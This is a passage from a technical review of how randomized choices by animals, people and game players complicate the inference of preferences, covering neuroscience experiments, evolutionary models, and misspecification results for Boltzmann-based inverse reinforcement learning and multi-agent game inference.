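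The rats faced one of three computer competitors. Competitor 1 looked for a bias toward one side after particular recent choices and rewards, but acted only on large biases. Some rats eventually earned rewards on up to 60 percent of trials against it, more than random choice could explain, so they must have learned to outpredict it. Competitor 2 acted on any bias, however small. Competitor 3 used boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak patterns into one strong prediction.

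To compare the competitors, Tervo and colleagues took the choices rats had made against competitor 1 and replayed them against competitor 3. The reward rate fell from 41.6 to 30.6 percent. But rats that actually played competitor 3 earned about as much in their first session as rats that played competitor 1, because their choices contained fewer patterns. In another set of sessions they averaged about 48 percent, close to what a perfect randomizer would earn.

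These rats could still have been following a very complicated plan based on past rewards. To find out, the researchers secretly changed the rules so that one sequence, such as left-left-right, always earned a reward. A rat that chose at random would get a reward on about 16 percent of trials, and one that repeated the sequence perfectly would get one on 33 percent.

Rats that had played competitor 2 discovered the sequence. By the third session they were earning rewards on 23.8 percent of trials, about the same rate as rats with more than 15 sessions of practice. Rats that had played competitor 3 earned rewards on 14.5 percent, no better than chance. In the first session they had produced the sequence by accident about as often as the other group, so they had the same opportunity to learn it. The researchers also simulated learners that tracked rewards after up to six earlier choices. No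 simulated learner both did as well as the rats against competitor 3 and did as badly as those rats on the hidden sequence.

The random choices that protected the rats from competitor 3 made them miss rewards once it was gone. Tervo and colleagues compare the rats' state to learned helplessness, in which an animal stops trying to influence what happens after repeatedly finding that its actions have no effect. A rat that had given up on prediction would be just as hard to predict as one that randomized as a strategy.

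### Changing the rats' strategy

Tervo and colleagues then used a drug to silence the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that researchers think helps animals track how their situation works. With the region silenced, rats that had mastered the hidden sequence stopped performing it, and their reward rate fell from 25.1 to 16.7 percent.

Silencing the region made the rats' choices more random against competitor 2 and raised their reward rate from 44.5 to 47.6 percent. It made no detectable difference against competitor 3, as one would expect if the rats had already stopped using the region to choose. Those comparisons involved only four and six rats, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

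The researchers could also change the rats' strategy through the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells that supplies the brain with noradrenaline. When they strengthened its input to the anterior cingulate cortex in rats that had played competitor 2, the rats no longer discovered the hidden sequence. When they weakened the same input in rats that had played competitor 3, the rats learned it, earning 22.2 percent by the third session. Each group had five rats. Changing the input changed the behavior in both directions, which is better evidence of a cause than a recording of brain activity would be.

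Tervo and colleagues say that no experiment can prove the choices were truly random. Whether they were makes no difference to a competitor that can't predict them.

The result is a serious problem for an observer who wants to know what the rat values. Suppose he assumes that the rat values each port by how often it has recently given a reward, and that it chooses by the Boltzmann formula. If the right port gave a reward on 70 percent of recent visits and the left on 30 percent, the gap in value is 0.4. With a β of 5, the rat should go right 88 percent of the time. A rat that ignores past rewards still goes right half the time, so the best-fitting β is 0. On the usual interpretation, this means the rat either doesn't care about rewards or is very bad at pursuing them. But these rats were hungry and kept starting new trials to get more rewards, which is better evidence of what they wanted than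 their choice of port.

### Noticing a reward without following it

A rat might ignore past rewards because its brain has stopped registering them. Aloor, Sit and colleagues (2026) looked for this in mice in *Behavioural and neural mechanisms for stochastic choices in mixed strategy games*. Each mouse licked to the left or right while a computer tried to predict its choice from its earlier choices and rewards. Over weeks of play, the mice moved from predictable patterns to nearly optimal random choice. Monkeys playing the same game used a similar random strategy but applied it differently.

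Aloor and colleagues recorded activity across the top of the mice's cortex and used a statistical model to infer each mouse's strategy at a given time. When mice were following rewards, the strength of the brain's response to a reward predicted the next choice. When they were choosing at random, the response was still strong but no longer predicted the next choice, and activity related to earlier rewards was weaker. The researchers conclude that the brain still registers the reward but disconnects it from the next choice.

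An earlier report on the project, *Understanding stochastic decision-making in competitive multi-agent environments* (Aloor, Gauld and colleagues, 2025), found less activity after rewards when mice chose at random, so "robust" may not mean unchanged. These findings also come from recordings, so they show only that the disconnection accompanies random choice. The evidence that researchers can cause such a change comes from Tervo's rats.

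A mouse can therefore clearly prefer getting a reward, respond to each reward, and still make choices that are uncorrelated with its reward history. Kikumoto and Mayr found that people also switch between predicting an opponent and choosing more or less at random.

The opponent's strength matters when comparing such experiments. The mice in *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game* played against the equivalent of Tervo's competitor 1, which ignores small biases. An animal facing such an opponent has less reason to stop following rewards.

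Some animals may randomize by instinct. Ventimiglia, Chamiec-Case and colleagues (2026) identified a circuit in male fruit flies that controls the decision to flee from a fight (*Neural circuits regulating social dominance implement a strategy predicted by evolutionary game theory*). When a fly gives up is partly random, as evolutionary game theory predicts. If a rival could tell when a fly would give up, he would only have to hold out slightly longer.

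### Learning to vary without an opponent

Trainers can also teach animals to vary their behavior by rewarding variety. Neuringer and Jensen describe pigeons that made eight pecks per trial across two keys and got food only if the sequence differed from each of the last five. The birds produced highly variable sequences, and varied them more when each had to differ from a larger number of earlier ones. But a stricter rule can also make food scarcer, and scarcity itself makes animals more variable.

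Belkaid, Bousseyrol and colleagues (2020) avoided this difficulty in *Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task*. Their mice moved between three locations and received pleasurable brain stimulation when a choice made their last ten choices as complex as possible. Complexity here roughly means how little a sequence repeats itself. The reward rule involved no chance. Circling the three locations earned nothing, choosing at random earned a reward about 75 percent of the time, and a mouse that memorized the right sequence could earn one every time.

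The mice became more variable and eventually earned rewards on about 75 percent of choices. A learning model fit their behavior best if their choices became more random over time, and the researchers found no sign that the mice had memorized sequences. A second group got rewards at random on 75 percent of choices, whatever they did, and mostly kept circling. Since both groups got rewards at about the same rate, a shortage of rewards can't explain the difference.

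When the first group moved to the random rewards, they kept choosing unpredictably, although circling would have earned just as much with less effort. Like the rats that had played competitor 3, they didn't seem to notice that the rules had changed.

The theorem about Markov decision processes still holds here, because a mouse that could remember its last nine choices would have a deterministic plan that never failed. For a mouse with a short memory, random choice is a good substitute. It gets the mouse fewer rewards than that plan would, but many more than its old habit of circling, and an observer who called it an error would overlook that improvement.

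### How evolution could favor noise

Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, ask whether natural selection would always favor animals or people who respond more sharply to payoffs. In their model, two players repeat a game. At each step one of them compares the current payoff with what the other action would earn, and switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β · gain from switching)).

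Here β is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. It works like the rationality parameter, except that Couto and colleagues let it evolve.

One of their games resembles a shared kitchen, an example that the Max Planck Society's *When noisy decision-making becomes a strategic advantage* uses to explain the study. Suppose each person gets 1 if both clean. If only one cleans, the cleaner gets 0.1 and the other gets 1.5. If neither cleans, both get nothing. Each person would rather leave the cleaning to the other, but would clean rather than leave the kitchen dirty.

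Suppose the noisy player has a β of 2 and the sensitive player has a β of 16. When the noisy player is cleaning alone and reconsiders, he stops 45 percent of the time, even though this lowers his payoff by 0.1. The kitchen is then dirty, and when the sensitive player reconsiders, she starts cleaning 83 percent of the time. Once she does, he gets 1.5 and has more to lose by switching, so when he reconsiders, he goes back to cleaning only 27 percent of the time. Over many rounds he averages 0.735 and she averages 0.628.

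If he had been as sensitive as she is, both would have averaged 0.727, so noise gains him very little in this example. That small gain is still enough to affect evolution. When players start out choosing blindly, β rises to about 5.6 and stays there. In most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where one action is always better for the individual, β keeps rising. The model has no penalty for being sensitive, so players don't stay noisy to save effort.

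Unlike a hare, which might benefit from being hard to predict, the noisy player benefits because the other player adjusts to him more than he adjusts to her. He also appears not to mind a dirty kitchen. An observer who assumed both players had the same β would conclude that he cared only an eighth as much as the sensitive player, although both receive the same payoffs.

Couto and colleagues find that the population splits in some coordination games. One group evolves a low β and chooses mostly at random, while the other evolves a high β and nearly always makes the best reply. A single β fitted to the whole population would not describe either group.

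### Varied individuals or a varied population

A population can also contain a mixture of behaviors that no individual mixes. Brennan, Lo and Zhang (2017), in *Variety Is the Spice of Life*, study animals that live for one season and make a single choice between two actions. Each animal in a lineage takes the first action with probability f. All animals face the same conditions, so a bad season hits everyone who made the wrong choice. In the long run, the lineage grows at the rate

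E[log(f · xₐ + (1 − f) · x_b)],

where xₐ and x_b are the numbers of offspring from the two actions and E is the average over seasons.

Suppose birds can nest in a valley or on a ridge. Three seasons in four are dry, and in those a valley nest produces three offspring and a ridge nest none. In wet seasons the numbers are reversed. A bird in the valley averages 2.25 offspring, compared with 0.75 on the ridge. But a lineage that always nests in the valley will die out in the first wet season. The fastest-growing lineage nests there with probability 0.75 and grows by about 71 percent a generation.

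The birds' three-to-one odds match how often seasons are dry. The odds would stay the same if valley nests produced six offspring in dry seasons instead of three, so they don't measure a preference, and neither do the odds of the searcher with the two cookie jars.

Biologists have called such behavior "adaptive coin-flipping", but Brennan and colleagues assume no intelligence or will. Since each bird chooses only once, it makes no difference to the lineage whether the bird decides by chance in spring or was born a valley nester. In a longer-lived species, an observer could tell the two apart by watching the same birds for several seasons to see whether each bird nests in the valley three times out of four or three quarters of the birds nest there every time.

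Brennan and colleagues also add mutation, so a few offspring behave differently from their parents. This keeps some badly adapted animals in the population, and they take over reproduction when conditions change. An animal that looks irrational today may have descendants that do well in another season, but that doesn't mean the animal is hedging.

### Noise that is poorly tuned

These models show that noise can be useful. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, studied a case where noise seems less well adapted. A forager feeding from a patch that is running out must decide when to leave for another. The standard theory gives a fixed rule for the best moment, but real foragers leave at varying times. Using data from 68 people and eight rats, Scholey and colleagues found that randomness in the decision to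 leave was enough to explain this variation.

Foragers adjusted their randomness to the average reward in their surroundings, but suboptimally. So even if an animal's choices become more or less random as its circumstances change, the change may not help it much. Under a wide range of conditions, variation in leaving times didn't depend on the rewards available, so an observer who took more variable timing as a sign that less was at stake would often be wrong.

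### Function without intention

Behavior can also serve a purpose without the organism intending it. Neuringer and Jensen give the example of *E. coli* bacteria, which swim straight when food is increasing and tumble in random directions more often when it is decreasing. Tumbling helps them find food, but nobody thinks they choose to be unpredictable.

Neuringer and Jensen argue that trained variability helps explain what makes behavior voluntary, since voluntary actions can be predictable or unpredictable depending on what the situation rewards. Their account fits the pigeons and mice well, but an animal could adjust its variability this way without knowing what it was doing. Similarly, Tervo's manipulations show that a brain circuit can turn reward-guided choice off and on, but not whether the rat meant to outwit the computer, had given up on it, or had no view of the matter.

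The rats also learned to randomize against a competitor that punished every pattern it could find, whereas nobody was trying to predict the UCLA students who varied their answers between lotteries. Even if the students' brains contain a similar switch, the rat experiments can't explain why they would want to use it without such a competitor.

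## Tests of reward learning when the noise model is wrong

An observer who fits the Boltzmann model to a rat that ignores past rewards, or to a tennis player who mixes her serves, has the wrong explanation for their behavior, but he may still learn what he needs to know about their preferences. Researchers have used proofs and simulations to find out which mistakes about behavior lead to mistakes about preferences. None of them studied people or agents who randomize on purpose, so their results apply to deliberate randomization only by analogy.

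### When a wrong model gives the right answer

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two rules for turning a reward function into behavior. The observer assumes rule f, such as the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, but the person really follows rule g. If her true reward function is R, he sees the behavior g(R). With unlimited data, he settles on a reward function R′ that would produce the same behavior under his own rule:

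f(R′) = g(R).

His rule is robust to this misspecification if R′ is always equivalent to R. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f would lead him to an equivalent reward function if it were correct, and that g never produces behavior that is impossible under f.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether R and R′ are equivalent. The weaker standard requires R and R′ to have the same optimal policies, so an assistant that maximizes R′ does what is best for the person. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, including policies that randomize.

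The Boltzmann model can be wrong in many ways and still meet the weaker standard. It identifies the right optimal policies exactly when two conditions hold. The person must take every action with positive probability, and her most frequent actions in each state must be the best ones, with all actions tied for best equally frequent. Her other choices can follow any pattern. Skalse and Abate think most algorithms would treat an action that never appears as rare, so the first condition may not matter much in practice.

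Under the stricter standard, the observer's noise model can be wrong only about β. For example, suppose three options are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to someone who picks them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers a gap in value of 0.69 between the first two and 1.10 between the last two. He ranks the options correctly, but he would choose the middle option for her over an even gamble between the best and the worst, although she values the gamble and the middle option equally.

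The optimality model, which assumes that people take only the best actions, is not robust to any error in that assumption. Under this model, the observer considers only which actions the person takes. If she follows any other rule, then for some reward function she takes a different set of actions, and he gets the best actions wrong. Under the Boltzmann model, he also considers how often she takes each action. Those frequencies contain more detail than he needs to find the best action, so some of the detail can be wrong without affecting his answer.

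### Why a small departure can matter

These results don't distinguish a slightly wrong answer from a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

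By this measure, a tiny change in behavior can produce the largest possible error. If β is 1 and a person values A 0.01 more than B, she picks A 50.25 percent of the time. If that falls to 49.75 percent, the observer concludes that she prefers B. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous model of behavior has this weakness, including the Boltzmann model. Considering only reward functions of a certain overall size doesn't help, because a reward function can be large in ways that don't affect choices, such as by giving every action the same reward.

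The distance does not account for how much is at stake. Someone who barely prefers A loses little if an assistant gives her B. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later and longer paper by the same researchers, notes that their proof shows problems only for reward functions very close to zero, which it describes as unlikely in practice.

That reassurance doesn't apply to games. In a mixed equilibrium, every action a player uses earns the same reward on average, however much the player cares about winning. A tennis player who mixes evenly over 400 serves might hit 205 to the left and 195 to the right, or the reverse. The observer would infer a slight preference for whichever side got more serves, and an assistant that maximized the inferred reward would serve there every time.

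Mistakes about the person's circumstances can be just as serious. Suppose her reward function adds 900 for entering a room and subtracts 1,000 one step later. If she discounts each later step by a factor of 0.90, the two cancel out and she behaves as if neither existed. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.91 values the two together at −10, so he may explain why she doesn't avoid the room by inferring that she likes it, with a value of 10. The same small mistake produces a larger error when the rewards and penalties are larger. Skalse and Abate show that a slight mistake about what each action leads to can have similar effects.

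These are worst-case results, so a single badly behaved pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. An observer with good reason to exclude such reward functions could do better.

### Does deliberate mixing meet the conditions?

Skalse and Abate's theorems cover a single agent in a fixed environment, so applying them to a game means treating the opponent as part of the environment. All the actions a player uses in equilibrium are equally good, so the player's mixing satisfies the weaker standard only if the player uses them equally often.

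In the matching-pennies game with a prize of 320, Top and Bottom both earn Row 75 and Row plays each half the time, so Row passes. Left and Right both earn Column 60, but Column plays Right seven times as often as Left, so Column fails. Row passes only because Column's payoffs are symmetric, which makes Row's equilibrium split even.

A small error in inferred preferences can lead to worse results when someone acts on it. In Walker and Wooders' invented tennis example, the server goes left 8 times in 15. An observer using the Boltzmann model would conclude that left is slightly better. If the server then always went left and the returner noticed, the server would win 58 percent of points instead of 65.

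In the bluffing game from the theory section, whether the bettor passes the test depends on the size of the bet. When the bet equals the pot, the bettor bluffs with half of the weak hands. Bluffing and giving up both earn 0, so the bettor passes the test. When the bet is twice the pot, the bettor bluffs with two thirds of the weak hands and fails. If an assistant concluded from this that the bettor likes bluffing and bet every weak hand, it would lower the bettor's average from 0.83 to 0.5 once the opponent started calling every bet.

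People who randomize without an opponent don't always pass either. Raiffa's cautious chooser splits her choices between betting on red and betting on black and never takes the sure 20, although she values each bet alone at 0. The theorems don't strictly apply to her, since her preferences don't come from a reward attached to each option. But an assistant that learned from her choices and could give her only one option would pick a bet, even though she would rather have the sure 20.

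Someone who enjoys variety for its own sake usually still takes better options more often when she makes a single choice, but she may not over a sequence of choices. Skalse and Abate consider a model in which people maximize total reward plus an entropy bonus at every step, and note that such people may often take actions that earn less reward. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to a room where she can take one of ten different rewards, each worth 0.5. If the weight on entropy is 1 and she doesn't discount, the second door is worth 0.5 + ln 10, or 2.80, to her. She takes it 86 percent of the time, and the observer wrongly concludes that it leads to more reward.

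### The cost in matching pennies

Suppose an observer applies the Boltzmann model to Column and, as described earlier, mistakes seven-to-one odds for a preference for Right. He then builds an assistant that plays for Column and always picks the option Column seems to prefer.

Column still earns 60 by always playing Right while Row plays Top half the time. But Row now earns 80 from Bottom and 40 from Top. Once Row notices and switches to Bottom, Column earns only 40. Column's original mixture would have prevented this, because it gave Row no reason to change.

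An assistant that plays for Row can do even more damage. The observer correctly infers that Top and Bottom are worth the same to Row on average, so the assistant always plays Bottom, perhaps because that is simpler. Row still averages 75 while Column keeps playing Left one eighth of the time. Once Column notices and switches to Left, Row gets only 40. Row would also end up with 40 if the assistant always played Top.

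| | Before the assistant | With the assistant, opponent unchanged | With the assistant, opponent adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column, always Right | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Row, always Bottom | 75 | 75 | 40 |

Testing the assistants against a fixed opponent wouldn't reveal either problem. When Row plays Top half the time, every strategy, including always playing Left, earns Column 60 on average. Over 100 test rounds, Column's average would usually fall between 56 and 64, whichever strategy the assistant used. In Skalse and Abate's terms, Column's true reward function is "trivial" in this environment because all policies are worth the same. The distance between a trivial reward function and any other is 0.5, which they describe as very large, yet the mistake doesn't lower Column's average payoff until Row responds.

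Even with a perfect model of how Column chooses, an observer who saw Row play only one fixed strategy could learn at most that Left and Right both average 60. Right actually yields 80 against Top and 40 against Bottom, but the observer couldn't rule out that both actions yield 60 whatever Row does, in which case always playing Right would be safe. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, under any of the standard models, a reward function that is good enough in one environment isn't guaranteed to be good enough when actions have different consequences, as happens when an opponent adapts. They leave environments with several agents, or with others who can predict an agent's actions, to future work.

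The loss depends on how well the opponent responds. Against the Virginia students who chose Top 96 percent of the time, always playing Right would have earned Column an average of 78.4 points, more than the 60 Column would earn in equilibrium, so the bad advice would have helped Column for as long as Row kept making that mistake.

### Simulated people with known biases

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how often a wrong model causes trouble, which a worst-case proof doesn't show. They used simulations, so they knew the true reward function. They programmed eight kinds of imperfect decision makers, including ones that look only a few steps ahead, overestimate their chances of a good outcome or choose by the Boltzmann formula. A simulated observer watched each of them in 20 random environments and calculated the probability of each of 64 possible reward functions.

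When the observer had the right model of the person, it learned more from 30 steps of behavior under seven of the eight kinds of irrationality than under perfect rationality, at least at their most informative settings. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of priorities, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her priorities were, so the observer could only guess and typically gave the true set a probability of 25 percent. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, which raised the typical probability to 50 percent.

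Boltzmann choosers can reveal more about their preferences than perfect maximizers, because how often they pick an option depends on how strongly they prefer it.

Assuming Boltzmann noise when the person had a different bias did much more harm than the biases themselves. The observer could end up with worse beliefs than he started with. In one example, a walker takes a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. An observer who assumes she can see both concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

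Part of this harm came from overconfidence. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by the logarithm of the probability he gave the true reward function, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and they set β at 10 in their comparison. A lower β would have made him more cautious. They also found that he often did much better when he assumed the right kind of bias than when he used the Boltzmann model, even if he was wrong about the bias's strength.

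The biases in these simulations help an observer infer preferences because they make behavior depend more on what the person wants. Equilibrium mixing has the opposite effect, since Column's frequencies depend on Row's payoffs and not on Column's own. The simulations therefore don't imply that deliberate mixing would be informative to an observer who modeled it correctly.

### Modeling habits instead of separate choices

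The ordinary Boltzmann model treats each choice as an independent random draw. Suppose someone has three routes to work and takes the second-best one four days in a row. If the observer knows how much she values each route, the model still predicts that she will probably take the best one on the fifth day.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, avoid this by applying the formula to whole policies. The probability that a person follows policy π is proportional to

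exp(β · J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward she can expect from it. After four days on the same route, the observer gives more weight to policies that take it and predicts that she will take it again.

They tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' moves no better than random guessing. The policy model adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes and predicted nearly as well as a model trained on many recordings of other people's games. Assistants built on the policy model also cooperated better than those built on the ordinary Boltzmann model, but their partner was a program trained to imitate people. Assistants that could remember the partner's earlier moves did about as well as those that couldn't.

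This study came closest to deliberate mixing in a simulation of people walking around an obstacle to pick apples. Some always went around the same way. Others chose a direction at random each time, though nothing in the simulation gave them a reason to be unpredictable. The policy model made better predictions even for those who chose at random, because it learned that they never turned back halfway.

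If an observer already knew the matching-pennies payoffs, the policy model would help him predict Column's choices. The ordinary formula gives Left and Right equal probability because both earn 60. With Laidlaw and Dragan's setting, which favors people who rarely randomize, the policy model would predict Right with 86 percent probability after Column played it in seven of eight rounds. But it would model Column's mixture as a habit, so it wouldn't predict that the mixture changes with Row's prize.

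Laidlaw and Dragan didn't test whether the policy model infers rewards better, but they expect it to. They argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behavior when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behavior. Skalse and Abate's first theorem shows that this claim is too strong, because a model can get most frequencies wrong and still identify the best policy. The ordinary Boltzmann model can also fit behavior exactly with the wrong reward, as it does when it explains Column's choices by a preference for Right that Column doesn't have.

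### A separate beta for each comparison

Skalse and Abate's stricter standard requires a person to have the same β throughout a task. If an annotator's β is 1 on some questions and 5 on others, an observer who assumes it is always 1 will overestimate the differences in value on the second group fivefold. Earlier researchers let β depend on the type of feedback, the annotator's expertise or the difficulty of the question. The 2026 proposal by Horter and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, lowers β for individual comparisons of a language model's answers when a cognitive bias seems likely. If D is the probability of bias that a second language model estimates, the formula is

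β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k determines how sharply it falls. For example, if k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice with a 20 percent chance of bias gets a β of 0.95 and one with an 80 percent chance gets 0.05. At the start of training, the first choice then influences the reward model about 20 times as much as the second.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers, such as probability puzzles. Their simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The language model chose the right answer 42.4 percent of the time before training. This rate fell to 1.8 percent after training with a fixed β of 1, but rose to 67.6 percent after training with a variable β. A smaller test with 21 questions showed a similar pattern.

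The method worked only when the judging model could detect the bias. For the 21 types of bias it detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, variable β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with fixed β. For the four types where its accuracy was close to chance, the gain was at most one point.

The fixed-β result also matters for deliberate mixing. A quarter of the annotators' choices favored the right answer, but the trained model gave it less than 2 percent of the time. The reward model learned which answer annotators chose more often, and further training pushed the language model to give that answer nearly always. Similarly, the assistant turned Column's seven-to-one mixture into always playing Right. If annotators split their choices because they wanted a variety of answers, this training could remove that variety.

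Varying β wouldn't prevent that, because the judging model assesses each comparison separately and a mixture is visible only across many. If an annotator deliberately picks a formal answer seven times out of ten and a chatty one three times, each choice may look reasonable. All ten would then get a high β, and the reward model would learn that formal answers are better. If the judging model wrongly attributed her chatty choices to bias, it would reduce their influence and make the preference for formal answers look even stronger.

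Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide which choices reflect what people really want. They could check the model's decisions because their test questions had right answers, which questions of taste do not have.

### Predicting without explaining

The best defense of the Boltzmann model is that it can predict what people do without describing why their choices vary. Skalse and Abate point out that when researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to imitate someone, the inferred preferences needn't match her true ones. Laidlaw and Dragan explain that reward-based models can often learn from limited data and tend to carry over to new settings more easily than models that copy behavior directly. The Boltzmann formula also describes some people who hedge or like variety, so researchers can use it without assuming that variation in people's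 choices is error.

The matching-pennies game supports this defense. The observer wrongly infers that Column prefers Right, but when he puts that preference back into the formula, it correctly predicts that Column plays Right 87.5 percent of the time. An assistant that chose its moves at random with these probabilities would play Column's equilibrium strategy and keep earning 60, however Row responded. The wrong inference can therefore be harmless in an assistant that imitates Column, even though it causes a loss in one that maximizes the inferred reward.

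The fitted formula can also stop predicting accurately when conditions change. If Row's prize fell from 320 to 80, Column's equilibrium use of Left would rise from 12.5 to 50 percent. The formula would still predict 12.5 percent, because Column's own payoffs had not changed. If the imitating assistant kept playing Left 12.5 percent of the time, Row could average 75 by always playing Bottom, and Column's average would fall from 60 to 45.

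## Tests of methods built for strategic players

The observer's formula for Column stops working when Row's prize changes, because the formula contains nothing about Row. Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning includes the opponent in the model. The observer assumes that the players are in some kind of equilibrium and looks for payoffs that would produce it.

To infer players' preferences, an observer needs to know the probabilities each player uses, but can see only individual choices. After watching one serve go left and the next go right, the observer has to estimate the server's strategy from many serves. The observer also needs to know which equilibrium the players are in. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can both step to their left, both step to their right, or each choose a side at random, and the same preferences fit all three.

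### The 2014 zero-sum method

An early method avoids both problems by assumption. In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) consider games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They assume that the observer knows both players' complete strategies, including the probabilities, that the players are in exact equilibrium, and that each candidate payoff table has only one equilibrium.

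This leaves a feasible payoff set of the kind described earlier, defined by linear inequalities. The observer picks from this set the payoff table he considered most probable before seeing any play, so the result depends heavily on his prior beliefs.

In Walker and Wooders' invented tennis game, the equilibrium strategies fit the true winning rates, but they fit another table of rates just as well. In that table, the server wins 72 percent of points after serving left if the returner expects left and 51 percent if he expects right. After serving right, the server wins 57 percent if the returner expects left and 81 percent if he expects right, so the server does better when the returner guesses correctly. A table with the average winning rate of 65 percent in every cell also satisfies the inequalities, and an observer who initially expected small differences between cells would choose it unless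 he had ruled it out in advance.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a simplified soccer game played by computer, in which a simulated player competed using the inferred rewards. When the method started with the weakest prior beliefs, the player had no chance of winning. With the strongest, the player did about as well as if it had known the true rewards. Knowing which rewards tend to rise and fall together mattered more than a good guess at the size of each one.

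### Inferring payoffs from log ratios

Later methods drop the assumption of exact equilibrium. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each player maximizes average payoff plus 1/η times the entropy of their own strategy. This gives the logit form of quantal response equilibrium (QRE), with η (eta) in place of λ. A zero-sum game has exactly one such equilibrium, so the observer no longer has to work out which equilibrium the players are in.

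Suppose a server wins 50 percent of points when the returner guesses right. When he guesses wrong, she wins an extra g_L points in a hundred if she served left and an extra g_R if she served right. Let x be the probability that she serves left and y the probability that he expects left. The logarithms of their odds are then

ln(x / (1 − x)) = η · [(1 − y) · g_L − y · g_R]

ln(y / (1 − y)) = η · [x · g_L − (1 − x) · g_R].

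Suppose the observer counts how often each player chooses left and finds that the server goes left 49.3 percent of the time and the returner expects left 67.3 percent of the time. The log odds are −0.028 and 0.722. If he knows that η is 0.1 per point, he can divide by it to get −0.28 and 7.22. This gives him two linear equations in g_L and g_R. Solving them gives a g_L of about 30 and a g_R of about 15, the values that produced these frequencies.

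The solution is unique only if the equations are independent, which Liao and colleagues call the rank condition. Here the condition fails when x and y add up to 1. It fails for the tennis player from the first section because she and her opponent both split evenly. Both equations then reduce to g_L = g_R, and the observer can't tell whether fooling the returner is worth 2 extra points in a hundred or 20.

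More actions give more equations, but the number of payoffs grows faster. Two players with ten actions each provide 18 equations for 100 payoffs. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that a few known features determine all the payoffs, so the observer has to estimate only the weight on each feature. If the rank condition still fails, their method returns a whole set of possible weights.

Tests of the method used simulated players who followed the model exactly, with η known. In a game with four actions for one player, six for the other and two unknown weights, the errors shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, as the theory predicts. In a game with six weights that the equations didn't fully determine, the estimates did not converge to the true payoffs even after a million rounds, but the behavior they predicted did converge to the true behavior.

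A longer game, with six steps and four possible situations, gave a similar result. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 cut the average error in predicted behavior by 66 percent, from 0.0071 to 0.0024, but the error in the rewards by only 41 percent, from 2.46 to 1.44. Good predictions of how the players behave against each other are therefore weak evidence that the estimated rewards are right.

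### The entropy term is an assumption about motive

The entropy term makes the equilibrium unique and the equations linear, but it also assumes that people mix because they make logit errors or value variety for its own sake. Liao and colleagues simulate players who fit this assumption, so their tests can't show what happens when people mix to avoid being predicted.

If the two players in the tennis example never err, the server goes left one third of the time and the returner expects left two thirds of the time. These frequencies add up to 1, so the rank condition fails. The equations also contradict each other, because the same expression would have to equal both −6.9 and 6.9.

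In real data the observer might not notice. Over 1,000 points, chance typically moves the sum of the two frequencies by about 2 percentage points. If he sees 34 and 67 percent, the equations have a solution, with g_L about 912 and g_R about 459. He would conclude that fooling the returner wins the server hundreds of extra points out of every hundred played, which is impossible. If he sees 33 and 66 percent, he gets about −912 and −459, as though the server wanted the returner to guess correctly.

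The estimates are so large because logit players come close to exact equilibrium only when a lot is at stake. An observer who has fixed η at 0.1 must therefore attribute skilled mixing to enormous payoffs. In tennis he would see that this is absurd, since nobody can win more than 100 percent of points, but in a game about money or status he might believe it. The ratio of the two estimates is still about 2 to 1, which is correct, but their sign depends on chance.

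### Estimating rationality as well

An observer doesn't know η. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) try to estimate it together with the payoffs. They work with the temperature τ (tau), which is 1/η. As with β in the Boltzmann model, choices alone can't separate τ from the size of the payoffs.

Their solution is to fix the overall size of the payoff weights in advance, usually at 1. The observer solves the linear equations for the weights divided by τ, then rescales the answer to the assumed size, which also gives τ. Besides the rank condition, the method requires that the players don't choose uniformly, so it can't be used on the evenly split tennis serves.

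Virk and colleagues simulated games with ten actions per player, five weights and a true temperature of 2. The table shows the average error in the weights after 10,000 rounds.

| Temperature used by the observer | Average error |
|---|---|
| Estimated from the data | 0.124 |
| 1 | 0.503 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| 4 | 1.045 |

The true weights had a total size of 1, so halving them all gives an error of 0.5 and doubling them all gives an error of 1. A wrong temperature therefore changed little besides the scale of the payoffs. The blind method did slightly better than the version given the true temperature, but it used the true size of the weights, which the other version didn't.

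In another test they gave the method the wrong size, from a tenth to ten times the true value. It still recovered the relative weights well, but its estimate of τ was wrong in proportion. An observer could therefore use the method to learn which outcomes matter most to the players, but not how much the game matters to them, which the observer would have to supply.

The blind variant would shrink the 912 and 459 in the tennis example to a plausible size and give a high estimate of the players' rationality. It would have the same problem with the sign.

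### Paths through a crowd

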